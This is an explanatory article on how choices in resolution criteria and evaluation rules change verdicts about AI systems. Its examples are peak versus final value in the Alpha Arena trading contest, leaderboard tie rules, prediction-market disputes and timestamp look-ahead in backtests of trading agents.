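# How small choices in resolution criteria reverse verdicts about AI systems

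## How a claim about an AI system becomes a verdict

Claims about AI systems usually start out loose, such as that one model is "the best", a forecast about AI "came true", or a new system "falls under the law". Before anyone can pay out a bet on such a claim, or enforce a statute, somebody has to write down what will count as true, including what to measure, on which tasks, on what date, and what happens if two systems tie. These written rules are called resolution criteria, a standard term on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people publish probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcome is known. Metaculus likens the criteria to a legal contract that forecasters accept by taking part. If two people reasonably read the same criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own.

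People can agree on what happened and still disagree about the verdict because of a single word. Traders put more than $59 million on whether the betting site Polymarket would launch its US platform before the end of 2025. That November, the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders then disagreed about whether a soft launch counted as going "live".

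Two sets of criteria that both seem reasonable can lead to different verdicts about which AI system is best, even when each system's behavior is unchanged.

### The chain of choices

Operationalization means turning a loose claim into something measurable. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) splits this work into two steps, following a scheme from the social sciences. People first narrow a broad idea, such as everything one might mean by "good at trading", to an explicit definition, and then build instruments to measure what they have defined. The paper uses "operationalization" only for the second step, though in ordinary use the word covers both. It separates the steps because they raise different disputes. Whether profit is the right definition of trading skill is a question for anyone with a stake in the answer, while whether the account balance measures profit correctly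 is a more technical question.

Some claims are too vague to ever reach a verdict. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test, credited to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively how the question came out. One of its examples of a question that has difficulty passing is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could see the whole future of AI and still not know what sort of goal the question's writer had in mind.

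A claim that reaches a verdict depends on a complete set of choices, called a specification. The specification fixes the system, the measure, the cases that count, the time, the source, the threshold, the tie rule and the default rule.

The system being judged is harder to identify than it sounds. A row on a leaderboard for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) is normally labeled with a model's name. But as Huang (2026) points out in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, the result comes from a whole configuration: the model, the prompts and control logic around it, a stopping rule, a budget, and a method of judging success. Testing a claim about the model alone would require a different experiment, with several set-ups around each model and several models in each set-up.

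The measure and the cases together determine the estimand, the exact quantity that a score estimates. For example, the estimand could be the share of 500 released coding tasks that an agent solves, or the share it would solve if every software project in the collection counted equally. The same log of runs can yield both.

Then somebody has to read the result from a particular source at a particular moment, the check time. The forum essay *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It launched one in time, but the question resolved No because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, and none came. The rule was clear, but it depended on confirmation, when most readers presumably wanted to know whether the launch happened. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires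 question writers to specify whether they are asking about the event or its confirmation, and presumes the "true answer" unless they stress otherwise.

Some evidence links the choice of source to disputes over outcomes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examines 529,408 Polymarket markets with a visible dispute history. Traders had formally challenged the outcome of 1,634, about one in 320. The adjusted odds of a dispute were roughly five times as high for contracts with no source that the researchers could identify as for contracts tied to a mechanical data feed. This is an association, and although the comparison adjusts for some other differences between vague and precise contracts, others may remain.

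Question writers can also be careless about smaller details, such as whether a threshold includes its boundary value. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model vet draft questions, partly by checking whether a cutoff means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%". A result of exactly 50% meets the first cutoff but not the second, so the wording determines the verdict.

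A tie rule picks a winner when scores are equal or indistinguishable. A default rule supplies the verdict when the evidence is missing or unclear. Metaculus has several defaults. An unstated time zone means Coordinated Universal Time, and administrators try to replace a defunct source with a functional equivalent. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if what happened remains unclear, and annul it if what happened is clear but the question itself was flawed. Defaults can also make one answer more likely. Metaculus notes that a heavy burden of proof, or an event that takes a lot of research to find, favors No on a yes-or-no question. Other sites wait for the evidence. A Polymarket contract on the best AI model of 2026 stays open if the leaderboard is offline at check time, according to the text reproduced in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

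Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts much of this into one line, which in simplified notation reads:

$$Y = f_{\text{test}}(\theta,\ \text{protocol},\ \text{budget},\ \text{judge}) + \text{noise}$$

$Y$ is the score that people see, and $\theta$, the only term that belongs to the model, is its underlying ability on the date of the test. The function $f$ changes with the test, meaning the benchmark and its version. The protocol is the way the model is prompted or run as an agent, the budget is the computing power it may use during the test, and the judge is whatever does the scoring. Costa offers the equation as a way to keep track of these factors and does not fit it to data. Anyone who reads a change in $Y$ as a change in $\theta$ is assuming that the test, protocol, budget and judge stayed the same. A dated forecast requires further choices, including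 a threshold rule.

### Reversals

Write $\rho(M, s)$ for the reading that specification $s$ gives for system $M$, and let $\delta(s) = \rho(A, s) - \rho(B, s)$ be A's lead over B. A reversal occurs when two specifications $s_1$ and $s_2$ differ in exactly one choice, the behaviour of A and B is the same under both, and

$$\operatorname{sign}\,\delta(s_1) \neq \operatorname{sign}\,\delta(s_2).$$

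This follows *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026), which calls it a rank flip. For a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a model has reached some legal limit, the fixed limit takes B's place. If the lead is exactly zero, the verdict depends on the tie rule, or on whether the criterion is "at least" or "more than" the limit.

The condition on behaviour excludes many cases, such as asking the same questions in another language. This requires collecting new answers, so if the ranking changes, the systems may really have behaved differently. Grading a stored set of answers against a new answer key meets the condition because only the specification changes. Lu and colleagues separate the two situations for this reason.

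Suppose two models each trade with an account for three days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Peak | Average | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 180 | 110 | 180 | 130 | 110 |
| Model B | 100 | 120 | 125 | 125 | 115 | 125 |

A wins on peak value (the highest point an account reached) and average value, but B wins on final value. The trades are the same in every column, so switching from peak to final value is a reversal in the strict sense. Something similar happened in Alpha Arena, a trading contest between AI models. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that DeepSeek led at one point but Qwen3 Max finished first.

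Now suppose a careless reporter compares A's balance on day two with B's on day three and announces that A is ahead by 180 to 125. The peak rule produces the same two numbers, but it compares each model's highest balance across all three days, while the reporter claims to compare current balances. Those were 180 to 120 on day two and 110 to 125 on day three, and they were never 180 to 125 at the same time. To spot the mistake, a reader has to know whether the figures are meant to be peak or current balances.

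In the other invented case, "Beta" scores 1500.4 on a leaderboard and "Alpha" scores 1499.6, and ties go to the name that comes first alphabetically. Beta wins if the leaderboard shows exact scores. If it rounds them to whole numbers, both scores become 1500 and Alpha wins the tie. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* reproduces a real alphabetical tie rule from a Polymarket contract.

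Lu and colleagues prove that if a change moves A's reading by $a$ points and B's by $b$ points, in either direction, the lead shifts by at most $a + b$, so any lead larger than that survives. Rounding moved Beta and Alpha by 0.4 each, for a total of 0.8, which was exactly Beta's lead. Rounding to a whole number never moves a score by more than half a point, so a lead above one point would have survived it.

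A verdict can reverse only if the two readings together change by more than the lead, but a change that large doesn't guarantee a reversal. In the trading example, switching from peak to average lowers A's reading by 50 and B's by 10. The total of 60 exceeds A's lead of 55, but A stays ahead because both readings fall, which shrinks the lead by only 40.

Lu and colleagues also found reversals in real data. They compared two systems for relation extraction, which read a document and list how the people, places and organisations in it relate to one another. They measured how much better each system did on relations within one sentence than on relations spread over several. Under the original answer key, this gap was 0.031 larger for a variant of a model called ATLOP than for its rival, P3M (uncertainty interval 0.017 to 0.046). Under a revised key, which added relations that the first annotators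 had missed, the difference became −0.005, although neither system's predictions had changed.

The new interval, though, runs from −0.019 to 0.009, so the revised key shows only that a difference which looked solid is no longer there, not that P3M has the larger gap. The systems were also retrained copies, which scored about 4 to 10 points below the published originals. Across 57 checks of this kind, the ordering flipped 13 times, and ten of those flips came from the same choice, between a fixed cutoff of 0.5 and a cutoff that the system sets. Reversals do happen, but the count of 13 overstates the number of independent ways to produce them.

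### Noise, different measures and plain errors

It matters why a verdict reversed, because the repair depends on it.

Noise can decide a verdict when scores are close. Two top entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, had success rates of 0.792 and 0.788, a difference of two tasks. A slightly different draw of tasks could easily have reversed their order, and a verdict based on so small a gap will flip under almost any change to the rules. Huang therefore names a winner only if the uncertainty interval for the difference lies wholly on one side of zero and the difference reaches a stated margin, the smallest gap that the rule treats as real. Huang uses a margin of two percentage points when nothing better is available. With every software project weighted equally, 39 of the 45 possible pairings among the top ten entries failed this test. More tasks or repeated runs may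 help separate the entries, or they may confirm that the gap is too small to matter, in which case the verdict should be a tie.

More data will not settle whether to judge by peak or final value. A reached 180 and B ended higher, and a thousand days of trading could make both facts more certain while they still supported opposite verdicts. People have to decide which quantity they care about, preferably before they see the results, or report both and drop the word "better". An investor who has to hold the account to the end wants the final value, someone studying how high a strategy can climb might want the peak, and averaging the two verdicts would help neither of them.

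The reporter who mixed up the days made an error and should correct it and discard the old number. Listing "A wins on mismatched days" beside the peak and final results, as if it were another point of view, would be a mistake, because no definition of trading success makes that comparison the right one. A larger sample would make the number more precise without fixing the error.

The sorting is not always this easy. The old answer key in Lu and colleagues' study marked some true relations as false. On the documents they examined, the revised key added 10,887 relations, 70.8% of which ran across sentences, so it changed the mix of cases behind the score as well as correcting errors. Lu and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the old verdict was wrong or was right about a different mix. Someone who has to publish a ranking can't leave that open, and will need an argument about which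 mix the score should represent.

A researcher can report a tie and Metaculus can annul a question, but a betting market has traders waiting to be paid. Of the 802,863 resolved Polymarket markets that Mahrous and Di Pietro collected, 99.6% paid out on one side. The other 3,491 ended in an even split, a void or some other settlement. When a market depends on AI systems' scores that are too close to tell apart, its tie rule still has to produce a winner.

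## Peak or final account value: the Alpha Arena trading contest

Alpha Arena tested how AI models trade with real money. DeepSeek led for a while, but Qwen3 Max won. Nof1, the organizer, describes the first season in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models (DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 Max from China, and GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the United States) each started with $10,000 and traded without human help from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Every two or three minutes, each model received a prompt with prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news. It could buy, sell, hold or close a position. Its only stated goal was to maximize profit, though it was also shown its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. Nof1 warned that a single run could not establish a permanent "best" trading model and that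 early successes might be luck.

### What an account was worth

The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow the price of a coin and have no expiry date (*AllocFlow*, 2026). A "long" position gains when the coin's price rises, and a "short" one gains when it falls. The exchange requires only a fraction of a contract's value as a deposit, so a small account can hold a large position. This is called leverage, and it multiplies losses as well as gains.

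Nof1 published a snapshot of Claude's account from early on October 20. The account stood at $12,296, while its contracts on bitcoin, ether and XRP covered coins worth $91,219, about 7.4 times as much. If all three coins had fallen by 1%, the account would have lost about 7% of its value.

Whether Claude was ahead in the snapshot also depends on whether paper gains count. Of the $12,296 in its account, $2,576 was profit on contracts it had not yet closed. Nof1 counted that profit, which put Claude up 23%. Without it, the account would be at $9,720, down 3%.

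### Who was ahead, and when

DeepSeek and Qwen3 Max took turns in the lead. ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* shows Qwen ahead on October 23. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* shows DeepSeek well ahead after nine days of trading, and Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* shows it still leading on October 31. The last column comes from ForkLog's report on the finish.

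| | Oct. 23 | About Oct. 27 | Oct. 31 | Close, Nov. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $12,246 | $22,031 | $14,764 | $10,489 |
| Qwen3 Max | $13,242 | $18,014 | $13,121 | $12,231 |

Polymarket's contract on the winner avoided this problem by specifying when account values would be compared. According to the terms reproduced in Accrue's *Alpha Arena AI trading competition winner?*, the contract would resolve to the model with the highest account value on Nof1's leaderboard when the competition ended, then scheduled for 5 p.m. New York time on November 3. Nof1's founder, Jay A. Zhang, wrote that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end". If the comparison had been set for three days earlier, the contract would have paid the people who bet on DeepSeek.

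A second contract, with $336,000 in trading volume, had conflicting dates. Its web address refers to Qwen being the most profitable model on October 24, but the rules shown on the market-tracking site Struct use the November 3 close. The mismatch probably did no harm, because Qwen was ahead on October 23 and also won the contest. If the date in the address had been October 27, the two dates would have given opposite answers.

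### Ranking by peak, finish, drawdown and Sharpe ratio

Let $V_t$ be an account's value at time $t$, and $T$ the end of the contest. Then

$$\text{peak} = \max_t V_t, \qquad \text{final value} = V_T, \qquad \text{maximum drawdown} = \max_t \left(1 - \frac{V_t}{\max_{u \le t} V_u}\right).$$

Maximum drawdown is an account's largest percentage fall from an earlier high. An account that goes from $10,000 to $20,000 and then to $12,000 has a maximum drawdown of 40%, even though it is still up 20% overall.

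The Sharpe ratio needs the return in each period, $r_t = V_t/V_{t-1} - 1$. It divides the average return $\bar r$ by the standard deviation $s_r$, which measures how widely the returns scatter around that average:

$$S = \frac{\bar r}{s_r}.$$

(Strictly, one first subtracts what a safe investment would have earned, but over 17 days that is close to nothing.)

AI World's *AI Agents against the Market* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's account had reached the season's highest peak, above $23,000, by October 27, with Qwen close behind, and that every account dropped sharply on October 29. Liana's *Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (2025), a software vendor's blog post, is the only source for the Sharpe ratio at the finish. It gives DeepSeek about 0.359 and calls that the best of the six.

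| | DeepSeek | Qwen3 Max | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | above $23,000 | at least $18,014 | DeepSeek |
| Final value | $10,489 | $12,231 | Qwen3 Max |
| Fall from peak to finish | at least 54% | at least 32% | Qwen3 Max |
| Sharpe ratio | about 0.359 | lower, figure not given | DeepSeek |

Qwen comes out ahead in the third row even though its exact peak is uncertain, because it fell from a lower peak to a higher finish. Calculating maximum drawdown would require the full record, since either account may have dipped lower before the end. The readings are too scattered to rank the other four models on peak. Two of them certainly had larger drawdowns than the 54% in the table, because on October 31 GPT-5's account was down to $2,473 and Gemini's to $3,307, or 75% and 67% below their starting balances.

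DeepSeek could finish behind Qwen and still have the better Sharpe ratio because the ratio uses the average of the separate returns, which can make performance look much better than the balance does. For example, an account that doubles and then halves has an average return of +25%, even though it ends with its starting balance.

The published Sharpe ratios also contain errors, or at least changes of scale. Datawallet lists Gemini at 0.65 when it had lost two thirds of its money, which would be the best risk-adjusted return on the board. A minus sign is almost certainly missing. Qwen's ratio is 0.030 in ShiZhen AI's standings and 0.31 in Datawallet's eight days later, with nearly the same balance. The two may have used returns over different lengths of time. If returns are independent, periods 100 times as long give a ratio about ten times as large.

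### Two sets of final balances

Reports agree on who came first and second, but not on the rest. Converting Liana's percentages to dollars gives this comparison:

| | ForkLog | Liana | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,230 | −$1 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 | $0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 | +$1,120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 | −$1,116 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 | +$1,262 |
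| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,734 | −$392 |

Gemini is fourth in the first list, and Grok is fourth in the second. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that GPT-5 lost more than 62%, which matches Liana's figure but not ForkLog's.

Fees can't explain the gap. If one list left them out, every account would be higher in that list by the amount it had paid. Qwen had paid $1,565 in fees by October 31, but its two figures differ by only a dollar.

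Different reading times may better explain the gaps. With leverage like Claude's on October 20, a 2.6% move in coin prices would change an account by about 19%, enough to cover Claude's gap. A rise in prices between the two readings would lift accounts that were long and lower those that were short. This fits the pattern, since Nof1 had observed that Claude almost never went short, while Gemini and GPT-5 often did. Grok fits less well because it also went short often in Nof1's early runs. For this explanation to hold, Qwen and DeepSeek would need to have had no open positions, or almost none, at either reading.

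Prices had time to move. ForkLog published about eleven hours after the close and said that the figures on the contest website looked even worse than those Zhang had shared. Some reports were also imprecise about when the contest ended. *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* (2025) is dated November 4 but gives the end date as November 5. Still, a reporter may have copied a number wrong, and none of these accounts lists the positions the models held at 5 p.m.

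The models traded on Hyperliquid, an exchange where, according to *Public Trader Identity* (2026), all trades and positions are public and final once the exchange's ledger records them. Anyone with the six account addresses could therefore settle the question by working out what each account held at the close and valuing it at that minute's prices.

### How orders fill

On a live exchange, the market determines the price at which an order fills. A simulated contest has to assume a price, and many simulations assume that every order fills immediately at the closing price. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested whether that assumption affects who wins.

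Twelve policies traded on the same artificial price histories under six execution settings. Five took their signals from language models, and seven were classical strategies such as buying and holding. The 2,462 runs included 302 repeats to check how much the language models' answers varied. In the near-ideal setting, orders filled immediately and completely. The default setting added a delay of one time step, a cap on order size and a price penalty for large orders.

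To compare two rankings, Xue uses Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of policies and check whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, then, leaving aside ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. In volatile markets, tau between the rankings under the near-ideal and default settings was 0.21 when Xue ranked policies by Sharpe ratio and 0.70 when he ranked them by total return. Twelve policies make 66 pairs, so 26 pairs changed order under Sharpe ratio and about ten under total return.

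In the near-ideal setting, the top five traders were all classical strategies, including one that allocated money at random. Under the default setting, four of the top five were language models. Someone who ran only one of the two simulations could have drawn a confident conclusion about which kind of trader is better.

Total return depends mostly on where an account ends up, while the Sharpe ratio also depends on how much returns vary along the way. If an account earns 2%, 1%, 2% and 1% in four periods, its total return is 6.13%. If delayed orders shift some of the gains so that it earns 3%, 0%, 3% and 0% instead, the total return barely changes, to 6.09%. The average return is still 1.5%, but the standard deviation triples, so the Sharpe ratio falls to a third of its earlier value. Xue's ratios came from only 12 returns per run, so one or two late orders could change them a lot.

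The language models could see their own accounts, so a delayed order might have changed their later decisions. To separate the effect of the rules from any such change in behavior, Xue replayed the decisions from the near-ideal setting under the default rules, using a smaller group of nine policies. The rules alone reordered the ranking, with a tau of 0.56, compared with 0.44 when the policies could decide again.

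The tau of 0.21 is an extreme result, though. It comes from a contest with two assets and 12 decisions, in which the leading policies had very similar scores, and its uncertainty interval runs from 0.00 to 0.52. With ten assets and a slightly smaller set of policies, tau rose to 0.85. Xue tested only the classical strategies on real prices, and tau stayed between 0.71 and 0.90 in those tests. Four of the five language models also ran through services that don't guarantee a fixed model version. The study is good evidence that a fill rule can decide a close, short contest, but it provides little evidence about how often that happens.

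Xue also tried to predict the changes in rank from each policy's own trading costs and found almost no relationship. An organizer therefore has to rerun the whole contest under the other rule, rather than run one simulation and subtract estimated costs afterwards.

### One model, four accounts

Nof1's next season, Season 1.5, made it harder to say what a model's return was, because each model traded in four modes: New Baseline, Monk Mode, Situational Awareness and Max Leverage. The season began on November 19, 2025. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) puts the total stake at $320,000, enough for eight models to start each mode with $10,000.

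The winner was a "mystery model" that turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.20. Smith reported on the news site Aigazine that it had returned 12.11% across all modes at the official close on December 3. Elsewhere, Aigazine gives its return as 34.59%, based on the $13,459 balance of its best mode, Situational Awareness. Aigazine also reports a "final" balance of $14,673 for that mode, and another item on the site gives $16,171. The accounts kept trading after the official close, which may explain the different balances. These are short news items, some based on posts on X, and are much weaker evidence than Nof1's own record would be.

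Grok 4.20 came first by either measure, but other claims depend on the measure used. Gairola (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models*, relays the claim that it was the only model to make a profit. That fits the totals across modes, but Aigazine reports that some rivals also had small gains in individual accounts.

Second place may have changed as well. Eight days after the close, GPT-5.1 was second across all modes with $8,912, far ahead of DeepSeek's $5,940. In the later standings, where Grok has $16,171, DeepSeek has $12,890 and GPT-5.1 has $11,868. These look like single-mode balances, but they come from a different date, so trading could have changed the order as well as the switch of measure.

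Aigazine also says that Grok's performance climbed from roughly 12% to nearly 35% in ten days. The 12% figure looks a lot like Grok's return across all modes, while the 35% figure is the return in its best mode. If so, much of the reported climb came from the change in what was measured.

Polymarket's rule for this season, as Struct reproduces it, refers to the "total account value for each model" and doesn't mention modes. The similar model names may have been more confusing than this omission. Struct's page is for a contract on whether xAI's Grok 4 would win, and its "Yes" shares traded for a fraction of a cent. An xAI model called Grok 4.20 did win, but Grok 4 was a separate, older entrant.

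Picking the best of four accounts overstates a model's performance even if the modes make no difference. If the four results were independent draws from the same bell curve, the best would average about one standard deviation above the mean. In a fair comparison, every model would get the same number of tries, and the result would be labeled as the best or the average.

### When a peak is a fair basis for a claim

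A peak is also a best-of-many figure, because it is the highest of many readings of one account. Checking an account more often can only raise the highest value found, so two peaks are comparable only if both accounts were checked equally often over the same period. Liana reports that DeepSeek's account peaked at $22,500, a gain of 125%, while AI World gives a peak of more than $23,000, and both could be honest readings taken at different times.

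Peaks also depend heavily on how much risk a trader takes. Suppose a trader has no skill at all, so that, fees aside, its $10,000 account neither grows nor shrinks on average. Let $p$ be the chance that the account ever touches $23,000. The trader could plan to cash out at that moment, and would then expect to end with at least $23{,}000\,p$. That can't be more than the $10,000 it started with, so

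$$p \le \frac{10{,}000}{23{,}000} \approx 43\%.$$

A cautious trader has almost no chance of reaching that level, but one that bets heavily can have close to a 43% chance through luck alone. With six models in the contest, it isn't very surprising that one did. Rising prices also helped. Cryptonewz's *China’s DeepSeek and Alibaba’s Qwen AI Beat Rivals in Crypto Trading Contest* notes that the two leaders' gains coincided with a rebound in bitcoin and ether, while DeepSeek was long on all six coins and Qwen had bet everything on ether.

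The final value isn't a reliable measure of skill either. By the same argument, an unskilled trader could have up to an 82% chance of finishing with Qwen's $12,231 or more. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a later six-week live test in which Qwen gained nearly 10% and DeepSeek lost 15.10%. Qwen also finished ahead of DeepSeek in Alpha Arena, but the later test used newer model versions and the market was different, so it adds only a little support for ranking them by final value.

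The case for final value is that it's what the account's owner has at the end. DeepSeek's $23,000 was partly a valuation of open contracts, and it would have become cash only if the model had closed them at about that time. A peak would be a fair basis for saying that DeepSeek "more than doubled its money at one point", or for settling a bet on whether a model will lead at any time before a deadline. It would also be fair if Nof1 had set a rule in advance that every model must sell everything and stop at $20,000, because DeepSeek would then have kept the gain. It's also reasonable to report a model's best attempt, along with the number of attempts, when later failures don't undo the achievement. For example, a model that proves a theorem on its third attempt has still proved it after failing on the fourth.

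Andon Labs chose final value for Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The original version reported several measures, including the mean and minimum net worth across runs. Vending-Bench 2 has one headline score, which Epoch AI describes as the agent's money balance at the end of a simulated year, averaged over five runs. A higher balance earlier in the year does not count toward the score.

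Averaging five runs reduces the effect of one lucky year, but it can hide failures that the old minimum would have shown. Suppose one agent ends four years with nothing and the fifth with $25,000, while another ends every year with $4,000. The first agent has the higher average, $5,000, even though its minimum is zero. A shop owner who gets only one year would probably prefer the second. A money balance also leaves out stock that the agent has paid for but not yet sold, so buying stock in the last week of December lowers the score even if it would have sold in January.

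## News timestamps in tests of AI trading agents

The models in Alpha Arena traded live, so none could act on future prices. Most tests of trading agents are instead backtests, in which a program replays recorded prices and news and the agent trades as if each past day were today. Anyone can repeat a backtest, but the recording includes prices and news from after the day being replayed, and the program has to hide them from the agent.

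### How a backtest joins news to prices

Suppose a company reports good earnings at 16:05 New York time on a Tuesday. The stock market closed at 16:00, with the company's shares at $100. On Wednesday the shares open at $104, because investors have read the news, and close at $103.

A researcher might start with one file of daily prices and another of headlines with the times they came out. The easiest way to combine them is by calendar date:

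1. The program shortens the headline's timestamp to "Tuesday".
2. It puts the headline in Tuesday's row, next to the closing price of $100.
3. The strategy finds good news in that row and buys at $100.
4. It sells at Wednesday's close for $103, and the backtest records a gain of 3%.

The strategy bought at 16:00 using news from 16:05. This is look-ahead, the use of information from after the decision. To prevent it, the program has to keep the full timestamp and use the headline only in decisions made after 16:05. The earliest trade in regular hours is then at Wednesday's open, for $104, and selling at $103 loses about 1%.

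Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, split a stock's daily return at the open:

$$1 + r_{\text{close to close}} = (1 + r_{\text{overnight}})(1 + r_{\text{after open}})$$

The 3% gain in the example combines a 4% overnight gain with a 1% loss (1.04 × 0.99 ≈ 1.03). The date join credits the strategy with the overnight gain because it assumes the strategy bought at a price from before that gain.

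### One headline rule, two results

The same mistake can make a losing strategy look profitable over hundreds of trades. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and bets against it after a miss or a cut. Returns are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade.

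| | Joined by date, traded close to close | Joined by publication time, traded from the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 (444 trades) | −6.7 (458 trades) |
| The 178 headlines from after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

If each after-close headline led to one trade, the other 266 trades in the first column lost about 15 basis points each on average, so all of the rule's apparent profit came from headlines that nobody could have read in time.

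The columns differ in both how the program joins the news and when the order fills, though, and changing either one would have stopped the rule from buying before the news. With a date join and fills at the next open, the strategy in the example would have bought on Wednesday morning, after the headline. With a join by publication time and fills at the close, it would have bought on Wednesday afternoon. Wang changed both at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the 38.7-point difference each change would have removed by itself.

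A later test in the same paper does separate them, using two AI models instead of a fixed rule. The models received the evening's headlines early, and Wang scored their decisions from both that day's close and the next open. For stocks with after-close news, the decisions beat the market over five days by 0.53% measured from the close and by 0.00% measured from the open. That fits the explanation, but the 0.53% could be chance. Its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was 1.5, and researchers usually look for about 2.

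Filling orders at the close doesn't distort a backtest much by itself. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed one backtest rule at a time, using daily price and volume data without news. Sharpe ratios moved by between −0.31 and +0.48 when signals that used a day's closing price also traded at that price, but rose by between 4 and 26 when signals that used the whole day's data traded at that morning's open. The distortion depends on how much the price moves between the assumed trade and the information behind it, and an earnings report can move a stock a long way overnight.

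Dehkordi and colleagues found the same split with models that read news about S&P 500 companies before the market opened. From January to July 2026, the readings of three commercial models had a small positive correlation, 0.074 to 0.077, with how stocks moved overnight relative to one another. Their correlation with moves after the open was about zero. The models seem to have interpreted the news correctly, but opening prices already reflected it.

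Correct timing doesn't always eliminate the profit. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, took headlines from after 4 p.m. or before 9 a.m., bought or sold at the next open, and closed the position that afternoon. In data from October 2021 to December 2023, GPT-4's recommendations earned 38 basis points a day before trading costs. The effect weakened over time and was stronger in small companies, which Wang's sample of 56 large stocks leaves out.

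### Vague timestamps

A program that joins by time still needs a rule for incomplete timestamps. Wang's benchmark treats a headline with a date but no time as published at the end of that day. If the time zone is missing, it assumes New York time, so a headline stamped in Coordinated Universal Time appears a few hours late. Dehkordi and colleagues treat a headline whose time is rounded to the hour as published at the end of that hour. They also drop market stories that outlets keep updating, because the text may be newer than the timestamp.

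Information about an event can also become available only after the event itself. A company's first quarter ends on March 31, but investors see the accounts weeks later. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore dates each filing from when the US securities regulator accepted it, and shows news to its agents 30 minutes after publication.

Readers often can't check these timing details. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies and could assess 14 of them on timing. None of the 14 fully documented both when each kind of information became available and how signals turned into filled orders. This finding is about reporting, so some of the backtests may still have handled time correctly.

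### Wang's benchmark

Wang built rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays three periods of the US stock market. The returns below are for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| Period | Trading days | SPY's return | SPY's maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally, to November 11 | 217 | +12.1% | 8.9% |
| 2022 bear market | 251 | −18.6% | 24.5% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | 253 | +17.2% | 33.7% |

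An agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of the 56 stocks. After every fifth close, it receives prices, indicators and up to three recent headlines per stock, all from before that close. Its orders fill at the next open and incur trading costs. Wang ran six models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. They range from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones, so the results may not carry over to larger models. The main analysis covers 91 runs.

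Even with perfect timestamps, a model may have learned the outcomes from its training data. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how particular stocks had moved in 2022, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. The correlation was 0.25 for moves after its training data ended. The benchmark therefore has named runs, which show real companies and dates, and blind runs, which replace them with codes and rescale the prices. In 43 matched pairs, the named run returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, mainly because the agents invested more of their money.

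Masking company names in news stories only partly hides which companies they are about. When Dehkordi and colleagues gave commercial models masked news and four possible companies, the models picked the right one 62% to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 28%. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study in which the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the models' training cutoffs. Memory may explain much of that fall, but Xu and colleagues point out that a later test period also has different market conditions.

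Wang also wrote a check for look-ahead in the replay program. It keeps the market data unchanged up to a chosen cut day, replaces every later price and headline with random data, and replays the agent's recorded answers. If anything the agent saw before the cut changes, future information was leaking.

To test this check, Wang planted each of four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, using four runs from each period. The first kind was the calendar-date join. The second added the next day's return to the prompt, the third moved headline times four hours earlier, and the fourth dated 5% of headlines three days too early. With three cut days at fixed points in each period, the check caught 36 of the 48 planted leaks. All 12 misses were in the 2026 runs, where it caught only the headlines dated three days early.

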